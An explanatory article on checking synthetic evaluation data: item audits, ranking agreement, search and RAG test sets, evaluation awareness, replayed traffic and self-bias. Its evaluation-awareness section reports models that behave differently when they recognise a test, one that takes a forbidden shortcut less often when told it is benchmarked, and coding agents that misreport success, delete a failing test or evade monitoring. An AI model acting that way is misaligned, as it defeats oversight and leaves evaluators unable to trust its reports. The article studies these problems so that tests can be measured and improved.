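Ballı recommends checking each generation condition separately before computing any score. A condition is a combination of writer model, language and prompt. Someone reads 15 to 20 raw items in full. A script then reports the lengths of the generated answers, the share that are identical to the correct answer, and the share that begin with a conversational opener or have fewer than three words.

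An evaluator should check the distribution of answer lengths, not just the average. If a limit cuts half the answers to 2 words and leaves the others at 40, the average is 21, which looks normal. Whether a short answer is a fragment also depends on the task. "45 days" is a complete answer to a question about the shop's returns policy, so the evaluator has to work out what normal answers look like before deciding which ones are too short.

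Checking each condition separately matters because a fault may affect only one. Suppose there are 20 conditions of equal size and every item in one of them is broken. Twenty items drawn at random from the whole collection would miss that condition about 36% of the time, whereas one item from each condition would always include a broken one. Quality can also vary between sources. In an audit of 690 test items described in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), the share that passed ranged from 42.6% for one source dataset to 83.6% for another.

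The auditors in that study judged the items without seeing how models had performed on them. This is sensible because an evaluator who already knows the scores may find faults mainly in items that gave unwelcome results. Ballı adds that if more than a single-digit percentage of a condition's items are broken, the evaluator should fix the condition or leave it out. That threshold comes from one case, and if two systems differ by only 2 percentage points, a 5% fault rate could change which one scores higher.

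### How many items to read

The number depends on how rare a fault the evaluator wants to find. Suppose a fraction *p* of the items in a condition are faulty and someone reads *n* of them, chosen at random. Each item is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find at least one faulty item with confidence *C*, the chance of seeing none must be at most 1 − *C*:

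(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 30% of items have a fault, the evaluator needs to read 13 items to have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. This number comes from ln(0.01) / ln(0.7) ≈ 12.9, rounded up, and it is much higher for rarer faults.

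| Fault rate | Items needed for 99% confidence | Chance that 20 items all look sound |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 44 | 12% |
| 5% | 90 | 36% |

Ballı's advice to read 15 to 20 items assumes a fault rate of about 30%, a figure taken from the test with the edited sentences. A sample that size is enough to catch a fault that ruins a large part of a condition, as the token limit did, but ordinary faults can be much rarer. *BenchBench* (2026), a study of benchmarks written by language models, reports an audit in which at least one of two raters found a fatal flaw in 5 of 146 items, or 3.4%. At that rate, a sample of 20 would contain no flawed items about half the time, and it would take more than 130 items to be 99% confident of including at least one. Even if all 20 items are sound, the fault rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

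The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every faulty item. The two raters in *BenchBench* agreed on 97.3% of the items and disagreed on four, so they must have agreed on only one of the five flawed items. A reader who notices half the faults effectively halves *p*, and would need to read 90 items instead of 44 to be 99% confident of finding a fault that affects 10% of items.

### Items that look sound but are wrong

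Counting copies and fragments finds broken text, and a quick read finds little else. To find an item that is well written but wrong, someone has to compare the question, the answer and the source. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic benchmarks, gives an example based on an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal. The question is which married couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal, and the stored answer is Salvör's parents, but the article never mentions a Sigurjón. None of the counts would flag this answer, because it has a normal length and no improper copying.

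Deliberately wrong answers can turn out to be true. A model asked for a false statement about the shop's returns policy might write "Members can return shoes after 40 days." Members have 45 days, so the statement is true, and a judge that accepts it would be wrongly marked down. The sentence reads well, so only a reader with the policy at hand would notice the mistake.

Ballı's evidence comes from one pipeline with one fault, and the test with edited sentences covered one kind of error, so neither shows how common such failures are elsewhere. The 98.8% success rate after the fix counts every answer that was not a copy, an opener or a fragment, whether or not it contradicted the article. Most of the answers probably did contradict it, since GLM then chose correctly every time, but that inference uses GLM's judgments to check the items meant to test GLM.

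## Testing whether synthetic results hold for real use

A synthetic test set can mislead even if every item passes its checks, because its questions may differ from the ones people ask. If the shop uses such a set to choose between versions of its chatbot, it needs to know whether customers' own questions would lead to the same choice. The standard test is to score the same systems on a synthetic set and a human-made one, then compare the rankings.

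### How Kendall's tau compares two rankings

Kendall's tau is a score for how far two rankings agree. To calculate it, an evaluator takes every pair of systems and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (*C*) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (*D*). There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of *n* systems, so if there are no ties:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average about 0.

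Suppose the shop has four versions of its chatbot. They rank A, B, C, D on customers' questions and A, C, B, D on the synthetic set. Only B and C change places, so five of the six pairs are in the same order and τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. If the shop adds a fifth version that comes last in both rankings, B and C are still the only pair in the wrong order on the synthetic set, but τ rises to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80 because nine of the ten pairs now agree.

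A high tau can also be luck when there are few systems. Four systems have 24 possible orders, four of which give a tau of at least 0.67, so a random ranking reaches that level one time in six. With five systems, a random ranking reaches 0.80 one time in 24. Tau changes in smaller steps when there are more systems, and with 15, each swapped pair lowers it by only about 0.02.

### Ranking systems that answer questions from documents

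van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, applied this test to systems that search a collection of documents for relevant passages and then have a language model write an answer from them. They varied the search and the answer-writing model separately, to see whether synthetic questions could rank both.

Van Elburg and colleagues had four human-made sets of 94 to 100 questions. Two were samples from SQuAD and ASQA, public benchmarks based on Wikipedia. The other two, Launchpad and Sales, contained real questions to chatbots that used documents from the software company Pegasystems. For each set, GPT-4o wrote 100 synthetic questions and answers from a sample of the same documents. The researchers left out filters such as round-trip retrieval to measure the simplest method.

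The first experiment kept the answer-writing model fixed and compared four search settings. Three returned only passages that met a minimum relevance score, up to a limit of one, five or ten, and the fourth always returned ten passages. The synthetic sets ranked these settings well. Tau averaged 0.84 over the four datasets when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, which measures how much of an answer's wording also appears in the reference answer. Two perfect rankings and two with one swapped pair each would give about the same average.

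However, BLEU had the best average. Two other measures of similarity to the reference answer averaged 0.67, equivalent to one swapped pair in every dataset. A measure called context precision, in which a model judges whether the search put useful passages first, averaged only 0.08.

The second experiment kept the search fixed and compared five answer-writing models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model, which was missing from the Sales results. Here the rankings often disagreed. Tau was moderate or high for some datasets and measures but negative for others, meaning the synthetic set put more pairs of models in the wrong order than in the right one. A company that chose its model with such a set could easily pick one that does worse with its users.

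Van Elburg and colleagues did not test statistical significance because they had so few systems. The two experiments may also have differed in difficulty. More passages generally led to better answers on both kinds of question, so a synthetic set could rank the search settings fairly well even if it only showed that ten passages are better than one. The result doesn't show that synthetic questions can distinguish between two similar search methods.

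### Why the rankings of models disagreed

Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the main explanation is *task mismatch*, meaning that the synthetic questions set a different task from the human ones. Synthetic questions were generally more specific and technical. One human question in ASQA asks how many state parks there are in Virginia, and its reference answer gives the growth from six in 1936 to 38 in 2016. A synthetic question from the same collection asks which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival.

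The synthetic questions were also easier. Systems consistently scored higher on them than on the human questions. A single passage was usually enough to answer a synthetic question, probably because GPT-4o wrote each one from one document. On most of the human sets, the system given only one passage did clearly worse than the others. This difference explains the very low tau for context precision.

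Easy, specific questions can hide differences between models. "How long do members have to return shoes?" has one short answer, which most models will find. A customer who writes "can I still send these back?" leaves out the delivery date and whether she is a member. One model may ask for the missing details, another may explain both limits, and a third may assume 30 days. If the synthetic set has no vague questions, it can't show which model handles them best. This problem affected the search settings less, perhaps because the same model wrote all the answers and would have treated a vague question much the same way each time.

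SQuAD had a different mismatch. Its human-written questions were very specific and their reference answers averaged four words, while GPT-4o's reference answers were much longer. A model that writes full sentences would score lower on the human set than on the synthetic one because of its wording, even if its answers were equally correct on both.

The style of the reference answers could also have favoured GPT-4o, which wrote the synthetic sets and was one of the five models under test. But the rankings disagreed even on measures that use no reference answer, so style can't be the whole explanation. The human sets also had some model style, because experts had made the Launchpad and Sales references by editing answers from the chatbots. Van Elburg and colleagues did not test the causes separately. One way would be to rewrite the synthetic questions to be as vague as the human ones and see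 whether tau rises.

### Synthetic collections for search engines

Researchers have studied ranking agreement most closely for search engines. A *test collection* consists of documents, queries and relevance judgements, which record how well each document answers a query. Studies differ in which of these they replace with synthetic ones.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) studied a collection with 51 real queries and 31 synthetic ones, 18 from GPT-4 and 13 from T5, an older language model. Human experts and GPT-4 had both judged the documents on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-4's judgements were 0.28 points higher on average, mainly because it gave many documents a 1 where the experts gave a 0.

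Search systems tended to score higher on the synthetic queries than on the real ones, and higher still with GPT-4 as the judge. Their rankings changed less than their scores. Rahmani and colleagues describe the correlations as moderate to high, and a later paper by Hatem and colleagues gives the range of tau as 0.72 to 0.91. With only 31 synthetic queries, some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since two samples of real queries would not produce identical rankings either. An evaluator can estimate how much by splitting the human set in half and calculating tau between the halves. If the halves agree at only 0.8, one could not expect a synthetic set to do better than 0.8.

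Hatem, Mammasse and colleagues (2026), in *STCALIR*, used human-written queries but automated most of the judging. Their collection has 105,201 passages of Algerian legal text and 100 queries. Several search models pick ten passages for each query, and annotators judge only those ten instead of a pool of 1,000. To validate the method, they applied it to the Arabic part of Mr. TyDi, a multilingual benchmark that already had human labels, and compared the rankings of 11 search systems under the two sets of labels. Kendall's tau was between 0.82 and 0.89, depending on the measure, or three to five swapped pairs out of 55.

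Those figures describe Mr. TyDi and may not hold for the legal texts. On Mr. TyDi, the ten selected passages included a known relevant one for 78.5% of queries, compared with 91.2% for the full pool of 1,000, so keeping only ten loses some correct answers. On the legal collection, Hatem and colleagues report that their full pipeline achieved a recall of 0.97, compared with 0.62 for a standard keyword search. This comparison is close to circular because annotators only saw passages that the pipeline had put in its top ten, so it could hardly miss any they marked as relevant.

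In *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), only the judgements were synthetic. The researchers took 46 common searches from the website of Brazil's federal audit court, rewrote some as fuller phrases, and had four of the court's auditors grade about 20 documents for each search. Three language models then graded the same documents, each with two prompts, which made six model graders. The table shows how closely each grader's ranking of 15 search systems matched the ranking from the auditors' average grades.

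| Measure of search quality | What it rewards | Tau for the six model graders | Tau for single auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 10 | Many relevant documents in the first ten results | 0.79–0.87 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Recall at 10 | A large share of all relevant documents in the first ten | 0.77–0.85 | 0.16–0.92 |
| nDCG at 10 | The most relevant documents near the top | 0.81–0.92 | 0.54–0.94 |
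| Mean reciprocal rank | The first relevant document near the top | 0.83–0.94 | 0.77–0.92 |

Fernandes and colleagues follow a convention from the search researcher Ellen Voorhees, who treats rankings as equivalent in practice if tau is at least 0.9 and as noticeably different if it is below 0.8. (With four or five systems, only identical rankings reach 0.9.) Most of the model graders reached 0.9 on the last two measures, but none did on precision or recall. The collection has only about six or seven relevant documents per query, so a single wrong grade can change recall a lot. The synthetic judgements were therefore good enough for some measures but not for others on the same documents and queries.

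Individual auditors sometimes did much worse than the models. The two with the lowest recall had left 99 and 87 of the 812 query-document pairs ungraded, which probably explains part of the gap. The models' results may also look better than they would with a more varied set of systems, because eight of the 15 were versions of the same keyword search. Fernandes and colleagues resampled the queries to estimate uncertainty, and many of the intervals extended below 0.9.

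### When the order is right but the scores are wrong

Tau depends only on order. Suppose three versions of the shop's chatbot answer 92%, 88% and 81% of synthetic questions correctly, but only 74%, 70% and 63% of customers' questions. Both sets rank the versions in the same order, so tau is 1 and the shop can safely pick the first version. But if the shop requires a chatbot to get at least 80% right before launch, the synthetic results would lead it to approve all three versions when none is good enough.

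The search studies repeatedly found this pattern. In a regression by Rahmani and colleagues, using GPT-4 as the judge raised nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1, by an estimated 0.21 in the baseline case. That is a large error when measuring how good a system is, but it has little effect on a comparison if all the systems' scores rise by about the same amount.

Accurate grades don't guarantee accurate rankings. In the Brazilian study, DeepSeek-V3.2 with a simple prompt gave grades 0.08 points above the auditors' average on a scale from 0 to 2. The Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4, which had to give a reason before each grade, was 0.52 points too high. Yet Sabiazinho-4's ranking by nDCG was closer to the auditors', with a tau of 0.92 compared with 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3.2. An evaluator should therefore check the grades or the rankings, depending on which the decision relies on.

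Tau also does not measure the size of the differences. Swapping two chatbots that are 0.2 percentage points apart lowers tau as much as swapping two that are 20 points apart, though only the second mistake would matter to the shop. It helps to check which pairs changed places before deciding that a synthetic set has failed.

### Synthetic scenarios that test behaviour

Absolute figures matter most in tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies or helps with a harmful request, because a developer wants to know how often the behaviour will occur after release. Real examples may be rare or dangerous to wait for, so evaluators invent situations that could provoke the behaviour. The shop might write a scenario in which an angry customer demands a discount that doesn't exist, and see whether the chatbot promises it.

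*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used language models to generate 154 datasets, mostly of short questions with a fixed choice of answers, to test for traits such as sycophancy. This made it easier to test for a new trait, but most items only tested which answer a model chose to a single question, and a model may act differently in a longer task.

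Automated auditing tools generate whole interactions. In Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, one model plays the user and simulates the results of any tool calls, adapting to what the model under test does. Another model then scores the transcript. By late 2026, such audits were part of Anthropic's published assessments of new models, including Claude Mythos 5.2.

These tools can explore far more situations than a fixed list of questions, but the tested model's inputs are still all invented, so the model may recognise the test and behave differently. Ordinary software doesn't have this problem, because a function like `isLeapYear` returns the same result whether or not a test called it. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*.

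### How well models recognise tests

In the first systematic measurement, made in 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from real use, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The AUC here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. It reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

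Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the transcripts and questions changed.

They also found two weaknesses in the earlier method. Needham and colleagues had chosen their questions by how well they worked with GPT-4.1, and using the same questions for other models understated the AUC by up to 0.08. The ratings of real transcripts also depended on which model was in the conversation, which explained 11.25% of the variation. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A study that takes its real conversations from a different mix of models could therefore rank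 the same 12 models differently.

Asking a model whether it is being tested gives an upper limit on what it recognises, since the question itself may raise the suspicion. Reading its reasoning can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models it examined almost never mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to six models. The probe could tell test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with an AUC above 0.7.

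Models have nevertheless become more likely to write that they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on research with OpenAI, describes a model that did so in 2% of cases early in a training run and 20.6% late in the run. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

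Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and Anthropic has tried to measure how often that happens. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator model with access to Mythos 5.2's internal activations reviewed each audit transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the investigator found signs that Mythos 5.2 had recognised a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, so a reader can't use it to correct the audit's results.

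### How recognising a test changes behaviour

Synthetic results may not hold for real use if models behave well only when they think someone is watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports some evidence of this from a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, the comparison covers one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

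Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem suggest one reason: a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it believes there will be no real consequences.

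A model's belief about the purpose of a test seems to matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a false one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

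*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its boundaries. The perceived purpose of the test could also explain Fable 5.2's behaviour, because the added line hinted at the benchmark's purpose by saying that it measured agent behaviour. Adding a line that mentioned only a test would help to separate the effect of mentioning a test from the effect of hinting at its purpose.

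An evaluator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every test makes the model look better than it is. The effect depends on the model and the scenario, and may be small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

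### Testing with inputs from real traffic

One response is to test models on real inputs instead of invented ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI has tried on several versions of GPT-5. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Graders then count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour.

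The researchers checked whether GPT-5.2 could tell these replayed conversations from real ones. They asked it to classify finished transcripts and searched its reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test or was thinking about oversight or grading.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
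| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in grading) | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics benchmark | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests no more often than real ones, but it recognised almost every traditional test. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

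Making an invented scenario look more realistic may not achieve the same result. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a model's awareness of being evaluated depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was, so a convincing company name and inbox won't help much if nobody would give an assistant that task.

Williams and colleagues also checked their forecasts against what happened after release. For the kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Over 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

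As with the search collections, individual figures could be wrong even when overall agreement was good. Williams and colleagues predicted that, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. On average, the method was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

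Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the results of the agent's actions. When this simulator had little information, a third model used to detect simulations mistook its results for real ones only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past results and read-only services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected if simulated and real results were indistinguishable.

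Replaying traffic also misses rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Invented scenarios are therefore still needed to test for rare dangers, even though models can distinguish them from real use more easily than they can replayed traffic.

Outside researchers usually have no access to recent traffic, but they can replay public conversations, which Sheahan and Carroll (2026) present in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* as a way to run similar checks. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to set a precise limit on how often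 a failure may occur.

*A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that a test can also be unrepresentative even if the model doesn't detect it. If the shop replays last winter's conversations to its new chatbot, they may contain no sign of a test. But if the shop has since allowed the chatbot to issue refunds, those conversations won't show how it uses that ability.

After release, evaluators can examine real use directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% of them, and of evading monitoring in a similar share. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported that the conversion was complete. This approach needs no synthetic inputs, but it can only find failures that have already affected someone, and evaluators still need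 an oracle to decide which sessions contain a failure.

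## Bias towards the model that wrote the test

Van Elburg and colleagues compared five models, including GPT-4o, on synthetic questions that GPT-4o had written. This overlap happens easily because the strongest available model is an obvious choice both to write a test and to take it. If the same model also grades the answers, it can favour itself in both the questions and the grades. Researchers call the resulting advantage *self-bias*.

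### Measuring self-bias

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, a study mostly by researchers at Google, compare a model's rank on its own benchmark with its average rank on benchmarks made by its peers. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the average rank of model *i* on the benchmark made by model *j*, and there are *n* models, then:

biasᵢ = *r*ᵢᵢ − (1/(*n* − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ *r*ᵢⱼ

Rank 1 is the best, so a negative number means that the model does better on its own benchmark. Suppose models A, B and C each write a test and all three take every test:

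| Model | Rank on A's test | Rank on B's test | Rank on C's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

C has the largest self-bias because it comes last on both of the other tests and first on its own. But if the true order is A, B, C, then A's test is exactly right, and A still gets a self-bias of −1 because B's test ranks B ahead of A and C's test ranks C ahead of A. The measure treats the average result on the other models' tests as the truth, and those tests may be wrong. Xu and colleagues accept this and describe their results as relative.

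### Three benchmarks, three winners

The study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. Models are trained on much less text in these four languages than in English. Each model wrote 200 texts for each of the six directions, following prompts that varied the topic, length and style. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues then turned the grades into ranks. The table shows the average ranks for translation into English.

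| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Each model ranked first on its own benchmark, so someone choosing a translator would have picked a different one with each benchmark. Claude came last on both of the other benchmarks and first by a wide margin on its own. Self-bias was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 separate results for the four languages. The exception was Gemini on Kurdish, where the self-bias was +0.005.

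With only two peers, one unusual benchmark can have a large effect. In Bemba, GPT's average rank was 1.18 on its own benchmark, 1.21 on Gemini's and 1.54 on Claude's, so nearly all of its apparent self-bias in that language came from Claude's benchmark.

### Writing the test and grading it

Xu and colleagues also gave the models one role at a time. To isolate the effect of writing, they scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a separate program for rating translations. To isolate the effect of grading, they had the models grade translations of 200 human-written texts per direction from FLORES-200, a public collection.

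| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Graded translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

For all three models, the bias from writing the test and grading together was significantly larger than the bias from writing alone. But Xu and colleagues do not mark the three writing-only averages as significant in themselves, and Claude's −0.093 could easily be chance. The evidence for Gemini and GPT is better because their writing-only bias, unlike Claude's, was significantly stronger for translation into English than out of it.

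Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound each other, but the middle row makes this less certain. For Gemini and GPT, grading alone produced a larger bias than writing and grading together. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the texts were different, but Claude is the only model for which writing the test seemed to add to the bias from grading it. Grading also produced more bias than writing for every model, so replacing the judge is more urgent than replacing the test writer.

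### Why a model does better on its own texts

One explanation is that a model avoids texts it can't translate. This is most likely when it has to write a reference translation with each text, as the models did in the main experiment. Xu and colleagues compared these texts with others that the models wrote without a translation. On Bemba, asking for a translation improved Gemini's MetricX-QE score from 8.49 to 2.73, where lower is better. GPT's improved only from 5.33 to 4.76 and Claude's from 4.07 to 3.89. Avoidance may matter a lot for Gemini, but it can't explain most of the bias. When the models wrote only the Bemba texts and still graded the translations, self-bias was −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT and −0.763 for Claude. The GPT and Claude figures are larger than those with reference translations.

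Another explanation is that each model writes in a recognisable style, and translates text in that style more accurately and grades it more generously. Xu and colleagues measured style with chrF, which scores two texts by how many short character sequences they share. They compared each text with the five most similar texts by the same model, which were on other topics, and with the five most similar by each of the other models. GPT's Bemba texts scored 37.78 against other GPT texts and about 32 against those of Gemini and Claude. Gemini's and Claude's texts were also most similar to others by the same model, but by smaller margins.

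In English, the pattern was much weaker. Claude's texts, for example, scored 36.85 against its own and 36.75 against Gemini's. Self-bias for translation out of English was also small, between −0.15 and 0.14, with no consistent direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model that is weak in a language relies on a few habits, which differ from model to model.

However, a model's good command of a language doesn't always remove the bias. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-ended questions like those people ask a chatbot. Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English but clear self-bias in Bemba. GPT's self-bias hardly changed across languages, at −0.205 in English, −0.208 in Korean and −0.218 in Bemba.

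The account is weakest on repetition. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba, the same sequences of words recurred at least ten times, compared with 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeated a single word dozens of times, and Gemini translated it into a normal English paragraph. Such repairs, which would give a model an advantage over its rivals, were rare. Gemini's translations kept the repetition in 90.4% of its broken Aymara texts, compared with 94.2% for GPT's and Claude's translations, a difference of about two texts out of 52. Claude also had the largest self-bias overall, although it wrote no such texts.

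More varied texts reduce the bias somewhat. Xu and colleagues selected the 50 texts from each set of 200 that least resembled the model's other texts, and compared them with 50 chosen at random. When MetricX-QE did the scoring, the selection reduced Gemini's bias from −0.207 to −0.170 and GPT's from −0.240 to −0.195. When the models also did the scoring, Gemini's bias fell from −0.342 to −0.250, but Claude's barely changed (−0.616 to −0.600) and GPT's did not improve. Selecting for variety also requires generating four times as many texts as the test needs.

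### When the answer key repeats the model's mistakes

The judges in the translation study had no answer key, but many synthetic tests do, and the key is another source of self-bias. A model that writes a wrong answer into the key is likely to give the same wrong answer when it takes the test, and to be scored as correct.

In the earlier question about two pairs of shoes, the right total refund is £56. Suppose model A answers £112 80% of the time and £56 the other 20%, while model B does the reverse. If A writes the key and later takes the test, its two answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A's answer matches B's key with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A's expected score on its own test is therefore 68%, although it is right only 20% of the time.

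*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If model *i* gives answer *y* with probability *p*ᵢ(*y*), its expected score is Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*)² against its own key and Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*)*p*ⱼ(*y*) against model *j*'s. For any two models, the sum of their scores on their own keys minus the sum of their scores on each other's keys is Σ (*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*))², which can't be negative. The two models therefore score at least as well on average on their own keys as on each other's, and the advantage grows with the difference between their answers, even if neither recognises any model's style.

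Yuan and colleagues then measured self-bias in seven models that wrote questions on mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's accuracy on its own questions by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, then subtracted the same ratio for a human-made benchmark. A positive difference means that the model does relatively better on its own test. The difference averaged 0.058 in language understanding and 0.103 in mathematics, where a model that is average on the human-made questions would look about 10% better than average on its own.

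To find the causes, they changed one part of the benchmark at a time:

| Possible cause | How the researchers isolated it | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions with the model's own key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject matter | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Writing style | Human questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

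Wrong answers account for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The effects overlap, since in mathematics they add up to 0.137 while the total bias is 0.103. OpenAI's o3-mini replaced human annotators in the second row, so its mistakes affect that estimate.

Style ranks last in this account but is central to the one by Xu and colleagues. Both accounts can be right, because the benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues used are in English, where the translation study also found little self-bias, and scoring against a fixed answer key gives no extra marks for familiar phrasing.

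Using a human-made benchmark as the standard avoids relying on peer models, but the models may have already seen its questions in training. Yuan and colleagues found signs of this in several of the models. Such exposure raises a model's score on the human benchmark and can hide its self-bias.

### How well mixing several authors works

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy, also called Silencer. The models first pool their ideas for topics and reword each other's questions. Each model then reconsiders the answer key to its own questions after seeing how the other models answered. Finally, the method mixes questions from all the models, taking more from those whose questions give results closest to those of the whole mixture.

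In mathematics, changing individual questions reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing questions written by different models in equal shares reduced it to 0.022, and adjusting the shares reduced it to 0.014. The correlation between models' scores on the synthetic and human benchmarks rose from 0.79 to 0.94. The full method used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the improvement probably comes from dilution. When three models each wrote a third of the questions, the remaining bias was 0.031, close to a third of 0.100. With seven models it was 0.008. Adjusting the shares made almost no difference with three models, so it would add little in a study the size of the translation experiment.

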